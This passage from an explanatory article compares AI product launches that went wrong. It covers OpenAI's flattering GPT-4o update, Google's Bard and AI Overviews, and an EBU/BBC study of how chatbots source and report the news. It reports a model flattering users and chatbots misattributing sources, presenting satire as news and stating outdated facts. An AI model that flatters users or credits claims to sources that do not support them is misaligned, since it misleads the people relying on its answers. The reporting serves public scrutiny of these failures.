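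OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a vague warning. It relied on the results, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a particularly bad guide because people like flattery and tend to rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI had also used much the same evidence to train the model as it did to approve it.

OpenAI also explained that it had mostly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, not to block a launch. The tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence was hard to measure. It also planned an additional trial phase with volunteers.

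Google's leaders received a clearer warning about Bard than OpenAI's did about its release. Google employees described specific dangerous answers and two reviewers wanted to block the release, whereas OpenAI's testers had only an impression. The public knows more about OpenAI's decision because the company explained it within eight days, while most of the details about Bard came from leaks. But outsiders have only OpenAI's own account and can't judge how strong the warning was, because the company did not publish the test scores or the testers' comments.

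### What the broadcasters found

These cases are too different to compare the companies directly. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a study in which four companies' chatbots answered the same questions.

In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", came from real audiences. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, how well they separated fact from opinion, and whether they added opinions.

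The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reported that 45 percent of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Gemini had by far the worst result.

| Share of answers with a significant problem | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| With sourcing | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| With accuracy | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% | 18–22% |

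Gemini was about as accurate as its three competitors. Almost all of its disadvantage came from sourcing. In only 4 percent of its answers were the significant problems all unrelated to sourcing, compared with 12 percent for ChatGPT and 22 percent for Copilot.

Gemini's sourcing failed in two main ways. It gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, and in 54 percent it credited information to a source incorrectly or in a way nobody could check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini introduced its explanation with "according to CBC News" but linked to five other sites. None of the other chatbots did this in more than 4 percent of answers.

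The wording of the journalists' questions may have contributed. The EBU suggests that Gemini responded to "Use NPR sources" by mentioning NPR instead of finding its articles. Few ordinary users would add such a request, so the 76 percent figure probably overstates how often they would have encountered a significant problem. But the other chatbots received the same request and mostly handled it, so the wording alone cannot explain the gap.

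Several mistakes resemble those in AI Overviews. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as a serious report, much as Google had done with The Onion. Perplexity also used satire without identifying it. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, even though Copilot's answer also included the date he died. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

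The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in an earlier BBC study. They had the most trouble with fast-moving or complicated stories. Of their answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, 47 percent had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

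The broadcasters have a stake in the results, because they compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their articles. They also judged what counted as significant. These concerns affect the 45 percent figure more than the comparison between the four chatbots, because a strict journalist would presumably have been strict with all of them.

Gemini improved in some respects between the BBC's two rounds of research, which collected answers in December 2024 and mid-2025. The share of its answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46 to 25 percent, but the share with sourcing problems stayed at about 47 percent. Across all four chatbots, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent. The second round included only 237 answers, or about 60 per chatbot, so small changes mean little. It also used only free versions,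 whereas the first included paid versions of three chatbots, so the comparison may understate their progress.

The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times, so the 76 percent figure does not measure today's Gemini. It also covered Google's chatbot, not AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found at least one link in every AI Overview they examined in 2026, but unsupported claims were still a problem.

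### Which faults were worse at Google?

Like Google, Microsoft failed to check an answer it publicised, and Apple advertised software that customers could not yet use. Staff at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI raised concerns before launches that went ahead anyway. Models from several companies also misread the pages they had found. None of these faults is unique to Google. But these launches are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show whether Google fails more often than its rivals.

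The companies' reactions are easier to compare.

| Product | What the company did | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Withdrew the demonstration | On the third day |
| The new Bing | Kept it running | |
| Apple's news summaries | Suspended them | About a month after the BBC complained |
| GPT-4o update | Restored the earlier version | Starting three days after the full release |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Paused them | Within about three weeks of the launch |
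| AI Overviews | Restricted them | Within about two weeks of the launch |

Google was not slow to react compared with these companies, but it kept AI Overviews running. Search had worked without them for more than 25 years, so Google could have gone back to its ordinary results as easily as OpenAI went back to its earlier model. Microsoft similarly kept Bing's chatbot running, but Bing had far fewer users.

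Google does stand out for its chatbot's poor sourcing and for how little choice it gave people. In 2025, Gemini had three times as many answers with significant sourcing problems as the next worst competitor. AI Overviews appeared by default, whereas Apple's summaries were optional and people had to visit Galactica or ChatGPT to use them.
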